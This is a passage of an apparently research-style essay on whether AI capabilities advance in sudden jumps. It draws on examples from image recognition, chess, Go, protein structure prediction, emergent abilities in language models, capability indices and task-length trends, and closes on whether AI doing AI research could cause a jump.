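AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also puts the jump at three years on this scale. AI Impacts prefers scales on which going from 2% error to 1% counts for more than going from 50% to 49%, and on these the jump is four or six years. All these figures depend on a single year of earlier progress. The formula would give less than two years if the 2011 winner had failed on 25% of pictures, and nearly eight if it had failed on 27%.

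Earlier winners of the ImageNet competition used support vector machines, which sort pictures into categories by features that engineers usually chose by hand. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which searches the whole picture for the same small patterns and learns from examples which patterns to look for. A practised person failed on 5.1% of the pictures, far fewer than AlexNet did, but its results led computer vision researchers to change methods.

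Speech recognition had changed in a similar way a year earlier. In *performance trends in ai*, srconstantin (2017) reports that progress on conversational speech was levelling off until 2011, when deep networks caused a sudden jump. Yet Nuance's dictation software improved steadily, so its users may not have noticed the jump.

### Chess

Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard hardware and gives them Elo ratings. If one program's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, its expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

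$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points therefore means a score of about 76%.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's top rating between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. Part of it came from the association moving some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed a large rise.

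IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the victory does not show up in this trend because Deep Blue ran on special hardware and the list compares programs on ordinary computers. The list therefore cannot rule out jumps by unusually expensive machines.

In chess, even a completely new method made only a modest difference at first. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its rivals judged positions by rules that experts had refined over several decades. In a hundred games against Stockfish, a leading program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72, a score of 64%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 100 points. In Go, the same approach had put DeepMind's programs thousands of points ahead of their older rivals.

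### Go

Go programs had a harder time because they could not simply calculate further ahead as computers became faster. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power helped them little between about 2000 and 2006. Programmers then adopted a new kind of search, which judges a position by playing out many possible continuations and spends most of its time on the promising ones, and faster and more numerous processors became useful again. Late in 2014 programmers began to add neural networks.

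In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. A chart from DeepMind (2017) gives Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, a rating of about 1,900. The other figures below come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

| Program | Known for | Elo rating | Hardware in the rating games |
|---|---|---|---|
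| AlphaGo Fan | Beating Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 of Google's own chips |
| AlphaGo Master | Winning 60 online games against top professionals, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 of Google's own chips |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learning without human games, October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 of Google's own chips |

The first step, from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan, was more than 1,200 Elo points. With that gap, the weaker program should win about one game in a thousand.

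The number of years of progress this represents depends on which forecast one uses as the trend. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which Brundage wrote just before the match against Lee Sedol, collects several. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off. Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, said in 2015 that it would take at most five years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade. Progress slowed after 2011, so updating Yamashita's extrapolation in early 2015 would have given a later date. Brundage thought AlphaGo might have been a few years early.

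He also argued that much of the first step came from larger inputs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. The smallest version of AlphaGo, with a single graphics processor, was only slightly better than Crazy Stone. The largest used 280 graphics processors and 1,920 CPUs. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional.

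This explanation fits the first step much better than the later ones. AlphaGo gained another 2,000 points in two years, while needing less hardware during a game. Silver and colleagues tested two design changes separately. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and combining two networks into one added around 600 more.

The most important change was in how the program learned. For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives every possible move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and estimates the likely result as a number $v$. A search then examines the promising moves in more depth and produces better probabilities, $\pi_a$. After the game, the program knows the actual result, $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the error

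$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

together with a small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The network learns to predict the winner and to choose at once the moves that previously required a search. The next search starts from this better network and finds better moves still.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it by 100 games to nil after three days. Its rating rose smoothly throughout. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programmers had needed more than thirty years to get Go programs from beginner level to superhuman play. A program can therefore improve smoothly during training and still make decades' worth of progress in days.

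### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists have long wanted to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods in CASP, a contest held every two years. Entrants predict shapes that nobody has published yet, and the judges do not know who made which prediction.

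The main score is the average of four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

$P_1$ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, $P_2$ the percentage within two, and so on. Random predictions score about 20. A score of 50 usually means the overall shape is right, and a score above 95 is as good as a laboratory measurement.

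Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to judge the 2020 contest, report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that overall progress almost stopped between the fifth contest and the twelfth, in 2016. The ideas behind the next advance appeared during this period. When a mutation at one point in a protein tends to accompany a mutation at another, the two points probably touch. Around 2010 researchers found a good way to separate direct links between points from indirect ones, and by 2017 neural networks were extracting distances from the same data.

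In 2018 the best scores for the hardest proteins rose from about 40 to over 60. DeepMind entered for the first time and won with AlphaFold. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had entered the contest himself, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that AlphaFold had advanced about 1.8 times as far as the field had recently moved between contests. With two years between contests, that is a jump of

$$(1.8 - 1) \times 2 = 1.6 \text{ years}$$

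The second-best group made about the usual amount of progress for one contest. AlQuraishi thought half of AlphaFold's improvement came from a few simple ideas and half from excellent engineering. Two academic groups had each found part of a comparable solution but were working separately and in secret, so he suspected the field might have combined their methods by the next contest.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 and made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. AlQuraishi recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that in 2018 he had expected scores above 90 for most proteins to take about ten years, so the result came some eight years early. He considered AlexNet's advance incremental by comparison.

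The size of this jump also depends on how it is measured. AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 for the hardest proteins, so in points the jump from just over 60 was about as large as the one in 2018. But the last points are harder to gain and matter more in practice. The judges had been trying for almost a decade to work out the structure of one protein from their own X-ray data, but they needed a good enough prediction to start from. AlphaFold 2's model, which scored about 80, let them solve it easily, whereas rival models that scored about 55 were too inaccurate.

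AlphaFold 2 used attention, as neural translation does, to select which related proteins to compare. Its designers also trained all stages of the calculation together to improve the final predicted structure. AlQuraishi had already published a system trained this way, though it was not competitive.

This is the clearest jump of the four cases, and it happened in a field with many researchers. Unlike Google in translation, DeepMind had no rival a few months behind. AlQuraishi judged that in 2020 the next-best group was roughly where he had expected the leaders to be in 2022. Christiano's argument that competition prevents jumps therefore requires many competitors with comparable engineering teams and computing power.

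Scores for predicting the structures of single proteins had little room to rise after 2020. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues found no recent increase in the share of predictions within one ångström of the measured structure. They attributed this to the limits of the measurements.

| Field | Earlier trend | New result | Size of the step | Main causes |
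|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Error fell from 28.2% to about 26% in a year | 16.4% in 2012 | 3 to 6 years | Convolutional network |
| Chess | Steady rise in ratings from 1984 | Largest rise in 2008 | 4 years | Stronger program and faster test computer |
| Go | Faster progress after 2006, then a slowdown | About 1,200 points in 2015 and 2,000 more by 2017 | From almost nothing to about ten years, depending on the forecast | Neural networks, a large team and more hardware, then better training |
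| Protein structure, 2018 | Long standstill, then renewed progress | Hard proteins from about 40 to over 60 | 1.6 years for AlphaFold | Neural networks that predict distances |
| Protein structure, 2020 | Rapid progress since 2016 | Median score of 92.4 | About 8 years ahead of one specialist's forecast | Attention and joint training of all stages |

The figures for Go and for proteins in 2020 are less objective than the others because they compare a result with people's expectations. None of the steps comes close to a hundred years of progress. The step in translation was about nine years for Google's users, at the upper end of the range.

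### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger language models

In the cases above, a new design overtook an old one. With language models, by contrast, a familiar design might suddenly gain an ability when developers make it larger.

A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which performance did not improve smoothly. They call an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about $2\times10^{22}$ operations, then scores rose sharply. Google's model LaMDA needed about five times as much training before its scores rose in the same way.

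Such a rise would be a jump relative to computing power, which DeepMind's safety plan assumes will not happen on a large scale. It would also be hard to predict, because forecasters have no trend to extend while results are close to zero.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates most of the effect. In a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is right, and the other only if the model rates the correct option above all the others. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, its scores rose smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

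A task with many steps shows how this happens. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it completes all $n$ steps with probability

$$p^n$$

For a task with 50 steps, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from about 0.5% to 60%. The next table assumes that each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last.

| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
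|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 0.6% | 94% | 74% |

Someone who tested only the 50-step task would have seen two useless models followed by a rapid climb. Testing the 10-step task would have given a much earlier warning.

The reply explains why the graphs look abrupt, but the change still matters because many real tasks have all-or-nothing results. A proof with one false step fails, and a program that is 99% correct may not run. If a buyer needs all 50 steps to be correct, the model's usefulness rises as steeply as the figures in the last column. Yudkowsky's complaint that people find smooth measures only afterwards also applies here, since partial credit helps a forecaster only if someone has already chosen the right way to award it.

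Compounding errors cannot explain sudden gains on tasks with a single short answer. Wei and colleagues mention a test in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, but Google's much larger PaLM beat chance. A smoother score may reveal gradual progress in such cases, but the ordinary score remains difficult to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and other colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to the wrong answers. Whether a model picks the correct option depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong one, and these probabilities are hard to predict as models grow.

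Later work also complicates the simple formula. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthened the tasks that models could complete, as the formula predicts. But errors were not independent, because a model that had made mistakes became more likely to make others. Larger models had the same problem, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. A change in training can therefore lengthen the tasks a model completes by more than its single-step accuracy would suggest.

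In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues identified random variation between training runs as another source of abrupt change. They trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks the copies fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not. The share of successful copies changed gradually with model size, but a developer who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. The pattern remained under a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the only cause. The clearest evidence comes from artificial tasks, and it is uncertain how much this explains the behaviour of the largest models.

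### Two steep rises in 2025 and 2026

Some benchmark scores have recently risen from almost zero to high levels within months. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in small interactive environments, similar to simple video games, where they must work out the rules themselves. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

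In percentage points, progress accelerated enormously, from about 7 points a month to more than 20. But benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a fairer comparison uses the odds, the score divided by its distance from 100%:

$$\frac{0.50}{99.50} \approx 0.005 \qquad \frac{30.16}{69.84} \approx 0.43 \qquad \frac{62.7}{37.3} \approx 1.7$$

The odds grew about 86-fold in the first four months and about fourfold in the next six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. These three scores are consistent with fast, steady improvement, but they are too few to establish a trend. There is also no earlier record from which to calculate a jump.

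The September figure also depends on the software around the model. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for all companies' models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own method for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation treats the lower figure as the comparable one. Plotting 99.9% alongside the earlier scores would create a large jump because the test conditions had changed.

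FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of extremely hard mathematical problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% fourteen months later. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI, which runs it, replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The revision dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Where the official answer was wrong, a model could lose credit for a correct solution, so the corrections may account for some of the rise. They cannot account for most of it, because correcting the answers would not take a system from solving about 5% of the problems to solving nearly all of them.

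The test is now too easy to measure further progress. There was also little time for warning, since systems still failed almost every problem in mid-2025.

### Where the gains in AI methods come from

If a few inventions produced most of the improvement in AI methods, one more could cause a jump. A jump is less likely if the improvement came from a long series of small steps. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured by how much computing power developers needed to reach the same performance.

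Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much performance dropped. Together, these improvements explained less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature explained less than another tenfold gain, leaving more than 99% of the estimated total unexplained.

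Gundlach and colleagues then compared how different designs improved with more computing power. Most improvements helped small and large models about equally, but the transformer's advantage over the older recurrent networks grew with scale. When they extrapolated this advantage to the largest models, they could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of it from the change to transformers.

An advantage grows in this way when a new method's error falls more steeply as computing power increases. Suppose that the error is proportional to $C^{-a}$ for the old method and $C^{-b}$ for the new one, where $C$ is computing power and $b$ is larger than $a$. The old method then needs more computing power to match the new one by a factor proportional to

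$$C^{\,b/a - 1}$$

If $b$ is 20% larger than $a$, a millionfold increase in computing power multiplies the new method's advantage by about 16. (The 20% is only an illustration.)

A single innovation accounted for most of a decade's progress, measured by its eventual effect. When it appeared in 2017, nobody was training models large enough to get the whole gain, which arrived over several years as companies spent more. This supports both Yudkowsky's view that some inventions matter far more than others and Christiano's expectation that their effects will build up gradually. The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates from small experiments to models thousands of times larger, where the relationship might change.

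### What the fields with jumps share

Before the largest steps in Go and protein structure prediction, the established methods had slowed down or stalled, while neural networks were beginning to work in the same field. Then a company with a strong AI team put far more effort into the problem than anyone had before. The same happened in translation. In chess, the old approach kept improving as computers became faster, so AlphaZero had to overtake programs that were still getting stronger.

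Neglect only partly explains these jumps. Go programming had few full-time researchers, but governments had spent billions of dollars on protein science, which produced the data AlphaFold needed. Both fields lacked a large team that could combine recent ideas and test them quickly. A big company is not always necessary. AlexNet came from three people at the University of Toronto, though its lead over the previous trend was smaller than AlphaFold 2's.

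In every field, the new methods had visible forerunners. Neural networks were quickly improving Go programs months before AlphaGo's first match, and they had helped to predict protein structures since 2016. These signs indicated where a jump was likely, but not how large it would be, as AlQuraishi's forecast shows.

Adding one more well-funded team to general AI would change the field less than DeepMind changed Go or protein science. A jump is more likely to come from a method whose advantage grows with scale. It took years for computers to become large enough for transformers, but a successor could use the large computers that already exist.

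## Whether jumps in single skills add up to a jump in general ability

The jumps in Go and protein science each involved one skill. General AI needs many skills, and a jump in one may barely affect the rest.

### Bottlenecks and averages

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses this point to argue that general ability will rise fairly smoothly. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on AI and employ thousands of researchers, who split the work into many smaller problems. If a system needs solutions to all of these problems, the unsolved ones limit what it can do, even when progress on the others is sudden. If the solutions can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions. Leaps on different problems will mostly come at different times, so the total grows more evenly than its parts. Researchers also try the easiest ideas first, so a single insight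 with an enormous effect becomes harder to find over time.

Suppose a system gets a score from 0 to 100 in each of ten skills and normally gains two points a year in all of them. Then one or more skills jump from 50 to 90 overnight, a gain that would otherwise take 20 years. The average score is a reasonable measure of general ability if strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, but the lowest score is a better measure if every useful task needs all ten skills.

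| What happens | Average score | Jump in the average | Lowest score | Jump in the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All skills are at 50 and one leaps | 50 to 54 | 2 years | stays at 50 | none |
| Nine skills are at 90 and the weak one leaps | 86 to 90 | 2 years | 50 to 90 | 20 years |
| All skills are at 50 and all leap | 50 to 90 | 20 years | 50 to 90 | 20 years |

When one of ten equal skills jumps, general ability hardly changes on either measure, as DeepMind's argument predicts. Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model makes things up, was 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. But GPT-6 Astra only matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the company's overall index.

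Averaging also smooths out ordinary surprises, but only if they don't all come at once. If the yearly surprises in each of $n$ skills have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and those in any two skills have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

The average of ten unrelated skills is about a third as erratic as a single skill. If the skills have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average is about three quarters as erratic, and adding more skills hardly reduces this.

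According to DeepMind's paper, surprises on different problems are likely to be at least partly unrelated. The paper cites several studies of how AI improves with computing power. Owen (2024) found that researchers can predict scores on two broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when computing power grows tenfold, but scores on individual tasks are often unpredictable. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that three underlying factors explain most of the variation in scores on eight common benchmarks, and that the most important factor rises smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computing power.

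These results support DeepMind's conclusion that general ability has grown smoothly. They support its explanation less strongly, because finding three factors behind eight benchmarks suggests that skills tend to rise together. That could be because larger models are better at almost everything, in which case the surprises in each skill might still be unrelated. A direct test of the explanation would check whether models that do unexpectedly well in one skill also do so in others.

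### When one leap is enough

The argument fails if the skill that leaps is the last one missing. In the table, the same 40-point leap does not change the lowest score when all the other skills are still at 50, but moves it ahead by 20 years when they have reached 90. The statistician I. J. Good expected something like this in 1959. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was close to a critical size, so people would go quickly from having no very good machines to having many.

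A jump in one skill can produce a jump in general ability only if it is the last skill missing. If two skills are still at 50, a leap in one of them leaves the lowest score where it was. The last skill also has to go from useless to reliable in one step. DeepMind's researchers searched the literature on emergent abilities for cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and found only a few. These included GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a test from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In both cases the computing power used in training rose roughly tenfold or more in one step, so models of intermediate size might have shown a more gradual rise.

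As with the first flight across the Atlantic, people could get some warning of a jump in general ability by measuring the strong and weak skills separately.

The argument also fails if a new method improves all skills at once. DeepMind accepts in its paper that a completely different kind of AI could bring new problems and a different rate of progress, and that its safety plan would then need fundamental changes. It considers a large jump from a new training technique unlikely but does not rule it out. Someone outside the company could also find a much better way to use a model already on sale, suddenly giving users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

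### How far reasoning models jumped

Reasoning models are a good recent test case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before they answer. If one new method can make general ability jump, the effect of reasoning should be visible in broad measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A single benchmark could not show this, because benchmarks usually become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The index therefore links many of them. It uses the S-shaped curve described earlier, in which $C$ is a model's capability, $D$ is a benchmark's difficulty and $a$ sets how steeply scores rise:

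$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a new one, and these shared results let a computer estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks for each model. It sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

The figures that Epoch AI published in September 2026 show the record rising from 130.0 in June 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 142.7 in December, with the full version of o1. To size this step, one needs the earlier rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it at 8.3 points a year for the period from December 2021 to April 2024. The formula for jumps then gives

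$$\frac{142.7 - 130.0}{8.3} - 0.5 \approx 1 \text{ year}$$

One year is a better estimate than the 3.7 years that result from starting the trend with GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. (An older edition of the scores gives 3.2 years.) The record rose by only 3.0 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes the later gain look larger, but this trend leaves out GPT-4's own big advance of about seven points over GPT-3.5 a year earlier. The later gain also came in two roughly equal steps, with o1-mini reaching 136.6 in September.

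A jump of one year is far below the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial. This is only weak evidence against larger jumps, because the index is too young to show them. It goes back to early 2023, or to late 2021 in Epoch's extended version. Even if all the progress from GPT-4 to the record of 174 in November 2026 had happened in a single day, it would have been a jump of less than six years at 8.3 points a year. A much higher score would not reliably establish a larger jump, since nobody can extend a trend of three or four years over several decades with any confidence. In Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecasting errors, the expected squared error has no finite value with only three yearly changes. The index would also be a poor measure of how far a system's ability exceeded the benchmarks if the system answered every question in them correctly.

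The index also works more like an average than a lowest score. A model can do very well on it while lacking a skill that most jobs require, so if that skill suddenly appeared, the index might rise by only a few points.

The forum post *General capability* makes a more basic objection by comparing the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. An extra point on Epoch's index always multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, so the unit has some meaning, but equal changes in odds may not be equal changes in ability. Stretching the top of the scale would make the step in 2024 look larger without changing the dates or the order of the models.

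### The faster pace since 2024

The most important change in 2024 was in how fast the record rose. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. But the 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later rate could be anything from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Epoch AI didn't test whether progress had been speeding up smoothly all along. Ho and colleagues, who found a change in the same month with an earlier version of the index, note that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break.

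Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including exponentials and hyperbolas, by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of four measures. On these measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so a sudden break is likely but not certain.

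The two analyses seem to disagree about the date, since the first reasoning models appeared five months after April 2024. This may be because the earlier analysis required its two lines to meet. If the record jumped in September, lines that have to meet can only fit the data by bending earlier. In Epoch AI's latest figures, the trend for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the other trend in mid-September 2024, and the two lines cross in about February if extended backwards.

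This gap gives another estimate of the jump. Models without reasoning were improving by about 6.4 points a year, so the gap is worth

$$\frac{4.7}{6.4} \approx 0.7 \text{ years}$$

or about nine months. The new method improved a wide range of scores within a short time, yet the jump was worth less than a year of progress. The faster growth that followed has mattered much more.

It may not have improved all skills, though. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and developers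 can train models on the results. Progress in writing, judgement or dealing with people may not have sped up as much.

The record then kept rising at this faster pace, in a nearly straight line of 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The new model was about five months ahead of the trend, at the top of Epoch's interval. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch calculates the index, which may explain some of the difference. Several more models would have to score above the old trend to show that the pace has changed again.

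Companies have also overtaken each other often. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, but the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, typically after about seven weeks. From o1-mini to the record of June 2026, each new leader beat the previous one by an average of 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of progress at the current pace. The largest gain was six points, from o1-mini to o1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead from a Google model on a separate index, from Artificial Analysis, in November 2026.

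Christiano expects this of a crowded field. But the ranking can't show how good a company's unreleased models are, and a successful new method would probably appear in those first.

### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon is more like the lowest score in the example than the average, because a long task usually needs several skills, and a system that lacks one of them may fail however good it is at the others. The table uses METR's estimates as Epoch AI lists them, and the doubling times are calculated from the models shown.

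| Model | Release | Length of task it completes half the time | Doubling time since the previous model in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | about 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 4 months |

These doubling times depend on which models one picks. When Epoch AI fitted lines to the whole series, it found that progress became about 40% faster in October 2024, a smaller change than on the index but at about the same time. There is no sign of a large jump after GPT-4, since no model in Epoch's list from then to the end of 2025 more than roughly doubled the previous record.

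The measurements become very uncertain for long tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over 20. Globaia, a website that summarises METR's results, gives a horizon of roughly 17 hours for April 2026 and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. A model that could do work that takes people a month might therefore not have a clearly longer measured time horizon than one that could do two days' work.

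### Ability and its effects

A model that is good enough at one valuable task can apparently also change a field within weeks, even without a jump in general ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. The record on Epoch's index rose by less than one point between late April and June, although Mythos Preview is not among the models that set it.

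Use can also grow because AI becomes cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, writes that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. A company that could not afford to use AI for a task last year may therefore start using it this year, with a model that is no more capable.

Greater ability does not always make a model more useful either. In *AI #197*, a newsletter on AI, Zvi found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical ways, and he continued to rely mostly on Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's experience, but many users choose their tools the same way.

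Economic output may respond much more slowly. DeepMind's paper summarises several forecasts. Nordhaus (2021) argues that extremely fast growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs to production, and concludes from the data so far that annual growth of 20% is at least a hundred years away. Acemoglu (2024) expected AI to add no more than 0.9% to American growth over ten years. By contrast, a model by Erdil and colleagues (2025) allows for world growth of more than 30% a year in 2045.

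Much of this disagreement is again about bottlenecks, now in the whole economy. A shortage of materials, energy or physical labour will hold back output if AI cannot replace them, even if its general ability jumps. If AI and robots can replace nearly everything that people do, output could surge soon after the last bottleneck disappears, even if AI itself has improved smoothly. Economic statistics are therefore a poor guide to whether general ability has jumped.

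### A test that could settle the question

A better test would track the weakest skills as well as the average. Researchers could choose a wide range of complete jobs in advance, including many where the work is hard to check automatically, and list the skills that each job needs. They would test every new model on both the jobs and the separate skills, and record how much computing power and research went into the model. If DeepMind is right, the weak skills will catch up at different times, and models will learn to do the jobs a few at a time. DeepMind would be wrong if a model that took only slightly more resources than its predecessor went from failing most of the jobs to doing most of them reliably.

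## Whether AI that does AI research could cause a jump

Comparing a model's ability with the resources behind it becomes harder once AI does some of the research. Better AI then means more and better researchers, who can build still better AI. Yudkowsky considers this feedback one of several possible causes of a jump, and many people who expect smooth progress think it could make that progress extremely fast.

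People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different amounts of feedback. METR (2026) notes that some apply it whenever AI contributes to its own development, others only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI improves itself without people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term and look for a *self-sustaining acceleration* that needs no additional human researchers or computing power.

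### Earlier tools that helped to make better tools

Many technologies have contributed to their own improvement. Nineteenth-century engineers used accurate lathes to cut the screws for more accurate lathes. Chip designers use computers to design faster chips, which then run better design software. Neither feedback loop led to runaway progress. The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily, doubling about every two years for decades. According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

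People set the pace in both cases. A faster computer could check a circuit sooner, but it could not replace the engineers who decided what to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think AI may be different because it could take over a growing share of the research, and eventually all of it. Their co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

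They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. (Tokens are the word pieces that a language model reads and writes.) A model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5\times10^{5}} = 20 \text{ million researchers}$$

The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Still, leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. Earlier tools, such as lathes and design programs, could not have enlarged the research workforce this much.

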